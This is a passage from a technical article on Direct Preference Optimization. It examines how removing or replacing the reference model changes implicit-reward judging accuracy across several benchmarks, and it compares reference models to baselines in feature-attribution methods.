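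Actual training may also not follow the theory closely. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues, and that it offers limited help in choosing training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence. In a run stopped this way, much of the effect attributed to the reference in theory may come from the starting model.

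## Scoring answers when the reference is missing or replaced

A DPO model can both write answers and judge them. Its implicit reward estimates which answers labellers would prefer, so developers can use it to choose among candidate answers or label new preference pairs without training a separate reward model. Computing this reward requires the reference model used in training, which developers often don't have. Since 2024, several teams have measured what happens when an evaluator omits the reference model or replaces it with another. Most of these experiments re-score a trained model without retraining it.

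### How a DPO model compares two answers

The evaluator feeds the prompt and the first answer to the policy, records the log-probability of each token in the answer and adds them up. The evaluator then runs the same text through the reference model and subtracts its total from the policy's. After repeating this for the second answer, the evaluator picks the answer with the larger difference. As before, neither $\beta$ nor the prompt constant affects the choice. The policy therefore counts as preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ when

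$$\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi(y_2 \mid x) \;>\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)$$

The right side acts as a threshold. Suppose the log-probability of $y_1$ is 20 nats below that of $y_2$ under the reference but only 15 nats below it under the policy. The policy then counts as preferring $y_1$, because tuning narrowed the gap by 5 nats. An evaluator who leaves out the reference sets the threshold to zero for every pair, and so compares only how likely the policy is to write each answer.

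The threshold is ambiguous when the reference model is unknown. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) complain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that some publishers of DPO models don't clearly document which reference they used. The publishers of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, for example, disclosed little more than that they had used DPO. An evaluator has to guess whether the reference was the base model or some SFT model, and two evaluators who guess differently can publish different accuracies for the same model.

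### RewardBench with and without a reference

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Guessing gets 50% of the pairs right. The pairs fall into four sections:

- Chat mostly sets an answer from a strong model against one from a weaker model.
- Chat Hard contains trick questions and rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different prompt.
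- Safety mostly tests whether the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. It also has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, where the helpful reply is the preferred one.
- Reasoning sets correct code against buggy code, and human solutions to mathematics problems against faulty ones from a model.

The team scored 14 DPO models with and without a reference. The table lists five that show the range of results. Its last four columns give the change in percentage points after removing the reference.

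| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 76.1 | 61.3 | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

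Without a reference, average accuracy fell for every model, by 4.5 to 18 points. Their ranking also changed. Mixtral had the highest average of the 14 models with a reference and the fifth highest without one, while Qwen1.5-7B-Chat moved from eleventh to first. The choice of a judge from this list would therefore depend on how the evaluators had handled the reference.

The losses vary widely across sections. Safety scores fell by about 10 to 49 points, while Reasoning scores never fell by more than 1.6 points and rose for 11 of the 14 models. A likely reason is that most of the code pairs in Reasoning differ by only one or two tokens. A model gives the two programs the same probabilities up to the first difference, so these cancel. The comparison then depends mostly on the probability of the bug itself, which is already low under a competent model, so the reference has little to correct.

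Length alone probably doesn't explain the losses elsewhere. Without a reference, longer answers tend to score lower because every token adds a negative number to the total log-probability. Lambert and colleagues point out this penalty, but they designed the benchmark so that preferred answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so the penalty should do little harm. The 250 harmless prompts in Safety may be an exception, since a refusal is usually shorter than a helpful reply. But those prompts make up only 34% of the section, so a model that went from getting them all right to getting them all wrong would lose 34 points, less than the 49 that Nous-Hermes lost.

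The Qwen chat models are the odd case. With a reference, they got only 54% to 62% of the Chat pairs right in the main results, while most other DPO models got 90% or more. Removing the reference raised their Chat accuracy by 25 to 36 points. Qwen's reference was undocumented, so the evaluators may have used the wrong one, although Mixtral's was also undocumented and Mixtral came first. But removing the reference also lowered the Qwen models' accuracy on Chat Hard and Safety by 27 to 31 points, so it can't have been useless. It may have been a model closely related to the true reference, such as the base model instead of an SFT model, but the results don't confirm this.

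Lambert and colleagues also tried a deliberately wrong reference, a "similar but different base model". They report, without figures, that accuracy dropped to about the level of random guessing. This is worse than leaving the reference out, which still gave averages of 60% to 67%.

The swap rule makes this result unsurprising. An unrelated reference adds its disagreements with the true one to the score, and over a long answer these can outweigh the change from preference tuning. Suppose tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one by 10 nats, a reward gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the substitute agrees with the true reference on the preferred answer but makes each token of a 300-token rejected answer 0.05 nats less probable, the comparison shifts by 15 nats in the wrong direction.

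### RM-Bench: the reference decides which kind of judge wins

RewardBench's pairs often come from different models, so they differ in style as well as quality. A second benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), removes this weakness by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write nearly all the answers, right and wrong, except for harmful text, which came from an uncensored Llama model. Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each of 1,327 prompts.

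They used the benchmark to test whether a DPO model or an ordinary reward model, here called a classifier, judges answers better when both are trained on the same preference data. The models came from the Tülu 2.5 family, and the reference was the SFT model tulu-2-13b. The columns show average accuracy for four training datasets.

| Judge | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
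| DPO model with reference | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Classifier | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| DPO model without reference | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

The DPO model beats the classifier on all four datasets with the reference but loses on all four without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models have promise as reward models, but this holds only for evaluators who have the reference. When the reference is available, Nectar also gives a better DPO judge than Chatbot Arena, but it gives a worse one when the reference is missing.

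A preference for short answers can't explain all of this. The plainer style, which is usually shorter, belongs to the right answer in three of the nine comparisons and to the wrong answer in three others. In the remaining three, the styles match. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would score near 50%, but the Nectar model without its reference scored 44.6%. Some other property of the text must have made wrong answers more probable than right ones.

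### When a model scores its own reasoning steps

Work on mathematics from December 2024 supports the opposite conclusion. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole, and training one usually requires a label for every step. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained only on labels for whole solutions already contains step scores, provided that its reward is the log-ratio of a policy to a reference. The score of a partial solution is the log-ratio of the tokens so far. PRIME, a later reinforcement learning method, uses such scores while the policy trains.

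The justification is an exact identity. Write $y_{\le t}$ for the solution up to step $t$. Then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

The right side is an exponential average of the implicit rewards over every way the reference model could complete the solution. For a finished solution, $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. This equals the ratio for the partial solution multiplied by the ratio for the continuation. Averaged over the reference's continuations, the continuation ratio equals $\sum \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum \pi = 1$, so only the ratio for the partial solution remains, and the two sides agree.

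In an invented example with $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the first step 1.5 times the probability that the reference does. From there, the reference reaches the right answer half the time and the policy 80% of the time. The ratio of policy to reference probability is then 2.4 for the finished right solution and 0.6 for the wrong one, giving implicit rewards of 0.88 and −0.51. The average ratio is 1.5, so the step scores $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, whereas the plain mean of the two rewards is 0.18. The step's score is an exponential average of the rewards, which lies between their mean and maximum. For fixed rewards, it moves towards the mean as $\beta$ grows and towards the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks.

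Changing the reference therefore affects a step score in two ways, through the rewards of the finished solutions and through the continuations in the average. Yuan and colleagues justify leaving the reference out by noting that the identity still holds if the reference is uniform. That is true, but a uniform reference completes a solution with random tokens, so the score no longer estimates how well the solution is likely to turn out. Whether the score still ranks solutions correctly is an empirical question.

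The question matters in practice because scoring with two models takes longer than scoring with one. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the solutions, generating and scoring them with two models took 2.4 times as long as generation alone, compared with 1.7 times for a scorer without a reference.

The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. They then used the trained model as a scorer to choose the best of several solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The scorer rated every step and judged a solution by its lowest-scoring step. They trained one scorer with the original model as the reference and another with no reference, then used each to score solutions both with and without the reference. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the scorer chose among 64 solutions.

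| Training of the scorer | Reference in scoring | Mistral 7B's solutions | Llama 8B's solutions | Llama 70B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one solution only | – | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Starting model, no further training | no | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| DPO with reference | yes | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| DPO with reference | no | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| DPO without reference | yes | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
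| DPO without reference | no | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

Removing the reference from the scoring of the first DPO model changed the result by one point at most. With 500 problems, a point is five problems, well within chance variation. The scorer with no reference at any stage averaged 50.3% over choices among 4, 16 and 64 solutions, against 50.4% for the one with a reference throughout. The table's only sizeable loss is on Mistral's solutions, where the scorer that never had a reference did 3.2 points worse.

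Yuan and colleagues explain this by the second row of the table, where the starting model, which had already gone through preference tuning at Meta, picks good solutions using probability alone. It gives good steps a high probability and bad steps a low one, so dividing by its probabilities penalizes good steps and favors bad ones. They consider this useful in training but unhelpful when choosing between finished solutions.

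The model that scored answers best solved only 25.8% of the problems when it wrote the solutions itself, down from 45.2% before DPO. Over the same training, its implicit reward had become a better guide to correct answers.

### Why the reference mattered in some tests and not in others

The threshold from the start of this section helps to reconcile these results. For a preferred answer, the threshold is the reference margin, so dropping the reference raises that answer's score relative to the rejected one by the same amount. This helps if the margin is positive on most pairs, but if the margin is negative and large, it outweighs what the policy learned from the preference data. The effect therefore depends on whether the reference tends to favour the good answers in a given test, and several features of the tests could affect that.

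The kind of task is the best-supported explanation for why removing the reference does harm in some tests and not in others. Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics, and on RewardBench, too, removing the reference did almost no harm in the Reasoning section, though it did great harm in Safety. Any competent model will often assign lower probability to code or mathematics that contains errors, but harmful instructions can be fluent, so their harmfulness doesn't lower their probability in the same way. RM-Bench also contains code and mathematics, but its test of the reference gives only averages over all domains, so it neither supports nor contradicts this explanation.

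Yuan and colleagues favour earlier preference tuning as the explanation, and a tuned reference plausibly has better margins than a plain SFT model. But earlier tuning doesn't seem to be necessary. The Zephyr and Tülu 2 models on RewardBench had only ordinary instruction tuning before DPO, and most of them also did slightly better on Reasoning without their reference. Prior tuning may matter more in chat or safety, but none of these experiments tried a preference-tuned reference there.

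Length probably contributes. In the mathematics experiment, all the candidates for a problem came from one model, so they should be fairly similar in length. Judging a solution by its worst step also keeps the penalty from accumulating over the whole text, whereas RewardBench and RM-Bench scores sum over every token. But the RM-Bench figures have already shown that length can't be the only cause.

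Who wrote the answers may also matter. A model tends to assign higher probability to text in its own style, so when two answers come from different writers, the reference margin partly measures whose style is more familiar. Subtracting the reference removes much of this effect. In the mathematics experiment, the competing solutions shared a writer, and the scorer that never used a reference did worst on solutions from Mistral, the only generator outside the Llama family. But sharing a writer does not by itself make the reference unnecessary. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers in RM-Bench, and removing the reference still lowered scores by 6 to 14 points. RM-Bench's three answer styles may have reintroduced the kind of variation that a single writer was supposed to remove.

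No experiment here changed one of these features while holding the others fixed. An evaluator could learn a lot with little effort by scoring the same pairs with the reference model alone, as Yuan and colleagues did with their starting model. If the reference ranks the pairs well above chance, the evaluator can probably leave it out, but if it ranks them below chance, leaving it out will make the scoring less accurate.

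### Implicit rewards generalise poorly even with the right reference

A low score from a DPO judge doesn't prove that the evaluator used the wrong reference. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute the reward by applying one extra linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the finished answer. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same training data and loss, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

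In the clearest experiment, the models learned to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four hand-written answers of each kind. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the team reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit models got about 2% right. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the reworded answers that disagreed.

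This happens because an implicit reward depends on token probabilities, and raising the probability of one token in training lowers the probability of others that could take its place. If "Yes" appears in a preferred answer, training on it can make "Certainly" less probable, although both express agreement. An explicit model instead relies on internal representations, which tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, with one-token answers and internal representations that stay fixed in training, the implicit model is exactly 50% accurate on tokens it never saw in training, because those tokens' log-ratios to the starting model stay equal.

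This case also shows how changing the reference can create a misleading result. With the starting model as reference, all pairs of unseen tokens are tied. Without a reference, the starting model's own preferences break the ties. If those preferences happen to be good, accuracy rises above 50% even though the model learned nothing about these tokens from the preference data.

On realistic data the weakness is smaller and depends on the test. When six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, the implicit reward models averaged 64.6% accuracy on held-out pairs and the explicit ones 75.2%. On paraphrased or translated versions of those pairs, the averages were 60.2% and 66.5%. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. A benchmark heavy in mathematics and code will therefore make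 implicit reward models look better than they are on general chat.

Razin and colleagues tested and rejected two other explanations for the gap. The first is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They tested this with a puzzle in which the model must recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one. The second explanation is that the gap comes from the reference term, which explicit models lack. The gap remained when they used implicit models without a reference.

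RewardBench offers independent support from the Tülu 2 DPO models, which it probably scored with the right reference, since they come from the Allen Institute for AI, where most of the RewardBench team worked. With their reference, these models averaged 48% to 53% on four older preference test sets, close to guessing. Starling-RM-34B, a classifier, averaged 71%. Neither it nor the Tülu models had trained on those datasets.

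DPO judges still did badly in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each task, Zhou and Li collected four answers in different styles and wrote four prompts, each making a different answer the most suitable. A prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, or for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO chose correctly in 55.4% of pairwise comparisons, and a classifier from the same family in 62.7%. In choosing the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%, the DPO model scored 31.1% and the classifier 39.3%. The test was hard for all 24 judges, and the best found the right answer 49.3% of the time.

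This design is unusually sensitive to reference error. The same four answers appear under every prompt, so a judge that always ranks them in the same order gets exactly 50% of the pairs and 25% of the four-way choices right. A wrong reference could easily produce such a judge. For example, if it assigns formal writing a lower probability than the true reference does, it raises the formal answer's score under all four prompts. Poor generalisation also leads to scores near chance, so an accuracy of 55% could result from either problem.

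An evaluator with access to the training data can often tell whether a judge's poor results come from poor generalisation or from the wrong reference. DPO training widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs, measured against the reference used in training. A judge that does well on those pairs and badly on new ones has probably generalised poorly. If it does badly even on the training pairs, the evaluator should suspect the reference first, and can repeat the check with other candidates such as the base model or a published SFT checkpoint.

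## Baseline choice in attribution methods and what it teaches about reference models

Years before DPO, researchers who explain the predictions of neural networks faced a choice similar to that of a reference model. Their attribution methods divide a network's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of a photo or the words of a sentence. Many of these methods compare the input with a second input, the baseline, which stands for "nothing present". Researchers have to choose the baseline, and a different choice can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

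### Why an explanation needs a baseline

Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attribution method credits the applicant's income with −0.2. That number only makes sense relative to some other income, perhaps the average one or that of a successful applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people make the same kind of comparison when they assign blame, by considering what would have happened without the supposed cause. Most networks can't run with a feature missing, so an actual input has to represent its absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photos and a vector of zeros for text.

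Using the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly, avoids the need for a baseline but can give no credit to a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

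Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, as it should.

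The credits always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

A second method, baseline Shapley, has the same property. It comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing a cost among players. One starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. In the notation of Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, this is

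$$\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x') = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

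### One product, two explanations

The function $f = x_1 \times x_2$ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). With the baseline (0, 0), the path to the input passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 1.5 along the path. Since $x_1$ moves by 2, its credit is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ moves by 3, so its credit is also 3.

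With the baseline (1, 3), where the output is 3, $x_2$ stays at 3 along the whole path, so the gradient for $x_1$ is always 3. Since $x_1$ changes by 1, its credit is again 3. The credit for $x_2$ is 0 because $x_2$ doesn't change. The credits add up to 3, the difference between the outputs 6 and 3.

Baseline Shapley gives the same numbers. Starting from (0, 0), the feature that switches first changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and the feature that switches second adds the full 6. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods give the same attributions for every plain product of features.

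Both explanations are complete, but one attributes half of the output to $x_2$ and the other attributes none. The model does use $x_2$, since setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. $x_2$ gets no credit under the second baseline only because it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

Attribution methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which sets the minimum, while baseline Shapley gives half to each. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each method is the only one that meets its own set of reasonable conditions. But both results take the baseline as given, so they do not help in choosing it.

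### How much the baseline matters in practice

Parts of an image can also receive zero credit, as $x_2$ did. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit for the prediction "killer whale". A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour. In their medical example, a patient's blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but a baseline of zeros gives it no importance.

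The way data is encoded can change an explanation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. They made a second network that took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value, and adjusted its first layer so that its predictions matched the first network's. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different maps for the two networks because zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. A baseline set to black in each encoding produced identical maps because its value shifted by the same amount as the pixel values.

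A black baseline can also produce misleading explanations. Kindermans and colleagues next added a constant image calculated from a drawing of a cat, and again adjusted the network to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but a cat appeared in the explanation of a digit with both the black and zero baselines. The cat is easy to notice in the map, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that a similar distortion in a language model would be much harder to spot.

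It is less clear how to represent "nothing" in text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four stand-ins for an absent word in the language model RoBERTa: a vector of zeros, the marker for a hidden word, the marker that pads out short texts, and the average over the model's vocabulary. Sundararajan and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that zeros work well. They acknowledged that no real word corresponds to a vector of zeros, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, which makes zero the natural limit for a word with no importance.

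That advice no longer seems sound. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares integrated gradients from a zero baseline with a method based on the gradient at the real input. The integrated version gives far too much credit to words early in the text and obscures "Columbia", the word that determined the meaning. Near the zero baseline, the network receives vectors unlike those in its training, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the total.

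Tests of explanations also depend on how they define absence. Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the pixels each ranked highest and measuring how far the correct class's score fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well, and so did a blurred copy of the photo. The blurred copy did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scored better when it represented missing pixels the same way the test did.

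*ICE* (2026) reports the same difficulty for seven language models. On short film reviews, explanations scored higher when the test deleted words than when it removed them another way, but for most models the order reversed on long reviews. In 18 of 56 English settings that used deletion, the explanation beat a random choice of words less than half the time. Most of these failures came from gradient-based explanations, which favoured function words at the start of a sentence. That is partly a fault of gradients, so the count doesn't measure the effect of the baseline alone.

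### Proposed remedies and their costs

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and has an output near zero, so that the credits add up to roughly the whole prediction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, object that several inputs may score zero, and give a cubic function with three such points. Their function has only one feature, which gets the same credit from all three baselines, but with two features the credits can depend on which zero-output baseline is used. For $x_1 \times x_2$ at (2, 3), where the output is 6, the baselines (0, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 0) all have an output of zero, but they credit $x_1$ and $x_2$ with 3 and 3, 6 and 0, and 0 and 6, respectively, so the output alone can't settle the choice.

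Averaging over many baselines avoids the problem of ignoring pixels of one colour, because few pixels match every baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi also suggest averaging when no single baseline is compelling. With equal weight on (0, 0) and (1, 3), the credits in the product example become 3 and 1.5. But someone has to choose the weights, and Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether averaging just postpones the problem, since a whole distribution of baselines now has to be justified. Liu and colleagues build their set of baselines by copying parts of the real input into a default input, and the default again depends on the task.

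Drawing baselines from the training data and averaging the results is less arbitrary, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that it gave reasonable-looking maps. This method needs more samples before the credits stabilize, and the images halfway between two photos still don't resemble anything in the training data. One could instead compare the applicant only with real people who share some of the applicant's features, which avoids impossible mixtures.

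This alternative has a worse flaw. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a linear model of diabetes progression that is given ten measurements but uses only three, and the other seven still received credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten equal credit, because no two patients would then have exactly the same value for any measurement. Any single measurement would identify the patient, so whichever came first in the order would get all the credit. The explanation would then reflect how unique the patient's data is and almost nothing about the model.

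Another remedy is to fit the baseline to the question. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline of the same age, which gives all the credit to things the applicant could change. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply this idea to a network's internal activations. They find the direction that corresponds to a concept such as "red", and build a baseline by removing some or all of that concept from the input's activations. They expect the best baseline to differ between applications.

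Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that a fitted baseline is harder to interpret, because the reader has to know what the baseline is. It can also mislead. If a bank explains every rejection using a baseline with the applicant's own age, it will always report that age played no part, even if its model discriminates by age.

The most radical remedy changes the network. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual baselines fail because they never appeared in the model's training, so its output for them is unreliable. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which a special marker replaces a random share of the words. To measure a word's importance, they replace the word with the marker and record how the output changes. The comparison is at least fair, because the marker appeared in this model's training.

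This helps only with models trained in that way. Measuring one word at a time also gives up completeness. In the product example with zeros for absence, removing either number lowers the output by 6, so the credits add up to 12 although the output is only 6. When two words carry the same information, the credits can instead add up to too little, because hiding either word may change the output very little.

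### The implicit reward as a comparison with a baseline

The implicit reward of an answer also splits into parts, one for each token:

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The right side has the same form as $f(x) - f(x')$, with the reference model's log-probability in place of the baseline's output. The log-ratio comes from Rafailov and colleagues' work on DPO, and completeness comes from work on integrated gradients. Treating the reference as a kind of baseline is an inference from the similarity of the two formulas, and neither paper proposes it.

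Consider an invented answer of two tokens, with $\beta = 1$:

| | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Log-probability under the SFT model | −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Log-probability under the base model | −3.0 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Credit with the SFT model as reference | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Credit with the base model as reference | +2.5 | −0.2 | +2.3 |

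The second token gets all of the reward when the SFT model is the reference, and the first token gets all of it when the base model is. Both rows of credits add up correctly, but as with attribution baselines, a correct total is not evidence that the reference was a sensible one.

The reversal comes from changes made during SFT. SFT raised the probability of the first token, which might be a polite opening word, from 5% to 67%, and preference tuning then lowered it slightly to 61%. The second token fell from 45% in the base model to 14% after SFT, then rose to 37% after preference tuning. Using the base model as the reference therefore credits the first token with a large increase that came entirely from SFT, and hides the second token's rise during preference tuning because its earlier fall was larger.

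A token scores near zero when the policy and the reference agree on it, however important it is to the answer, much as $x_2$ received zero credit. At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference are identical, so every token scores exactly zero. *LIG* (2026), which traces the flow of information inside language models, encounters the same problem in attribution. When a token serves as its own baseline, its credit is zero by construction, so the method has to estimate that credit from a second calculation with a zero baseline.

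Some of the remedies carry over as well, though this too is inference. Averaging the scores from the two references gives the first token 1.2 and the second 0.4. A single reference equal to the unnormalized geometric mean of the two models' probabilities would give the same scores. The average measures neither the effect of preference tuning alone nor the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning. It gives the first token the higher score, although preference tuning made that token less likely, and it counts only half of what SFT contributed.

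An evaluator could also fit a reference to data, much as Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred answers when the SFT model is unavailable. They use this substitute as the reference in training, so it is the right one for scoring the resulting policy. It would be a doubtful choice for a policy that somebody else trained, because a model trained on the preferred answers already favours them. The log-ratio would then probably understate how much preference tuning had taught the policy to favour those answers.

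The practice of choosing a reference to fit the question carries over best from attribution methods to reference models. The SFT model and the policy share most of what SFT taught, just as the baseline in the loan example shares the applicant's age, so the remaining credit belongs mostly to preference tuning. The base model suits questions about everything that happened after pretraining. The objection carries over too, because a developer who reports only token scores against the SFT model can truthfully show that preference tuning did not encourage a bad habit without disclosing whether SFT introduced it.

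### Where the analogy fails

An attribution method compares one network's outputs on two inputs, while the implicit reward compares two networks on the same text. The implicit reward therefore scores the tokens in the output but doesn't explain what caused them. A score of +1.0 means that the second token is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model, given the prompt and the first token. To find out which words in the prompt led the policy to write that token, a researcher would need an attribution method with its own baseline, applied to the policy's log-probability or to the log-ratio.

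This makes the reference easier to work with than a baseline in some respects. Language models generate tokens in a fixed order, so there is no path to choose between baseline and input, and methods can't disagree the way integrated gradients and baseline Shapley do. The cat trick also fails, because the implicit reward depends only on the two models' probabilities. Rewriting a network's internals without changing those probabilities leaves every token's score the same. Unfamiliar inputs are still partly a problem when the reference is a base model that was trained on little text in the style of a chat assistant.

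In DPO, the training reference sets a threshold for every preference pair, so a different reference would have produced a different policy. Changing the baseline in an attribution method leaves the finished network unchanged. The experiments on attribution baselines are therefore evidence about re-scoring at most, and they don't show which reference to use in retraining.

Steerling-8B complicates this contrast because its marker for hidden words was used in training, and a different way of hiding words would presumably have produced a different model. But the marker hid words that the model had to reconstruct, while the reference in DPO sets the standard by which training compares one answer with another. Training with the marker makes the model's response to it meaningful, but doesn't show that the marker is the right way to represent missing words for every question.

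The most important difference is that there is a reason to treat the training reference as correct, and no ordinary attribution baseline has one. Under the assumptions of DPO, the log-ratio to the training reference recovers the reward behind the preference labels, up to a constant for each prompt, and the log-ratio to any other model does not. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline, because nobody knows the true explanation of a network's prediction. Preference labels do allow a check, since an evaluator can hold back some labelled pairs and see which reference predicts them best. Accuracy on RewardBench fell to about chance with a deliberately wrong reference.

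The claim covers only the reward that preference tuning fitted, though, and it depends on how well training fitted the labels. Leaving out the reference model hardly changed the results in the mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

The claim also does not extend to single tokens in the same way. *From r to Q* showed that even an ideal policy's token scores also reflect the continuations each token leads to, so in a longer answer a token can score +1.0 without labellers having liked the word itself. A developer who colours the words of an answer by their log-ratios should expect this ambiguity even with the correct reference.

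## How the reference decides which preference pairs DPO learns

In DPO training, the reference margin controls how strongly each preference pair affects the policy. Some pairs lose most of their effect while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. The choice of reference therefore affects which of the labellers' preferences show up in the policy's probabilities.

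### The weight on each pair

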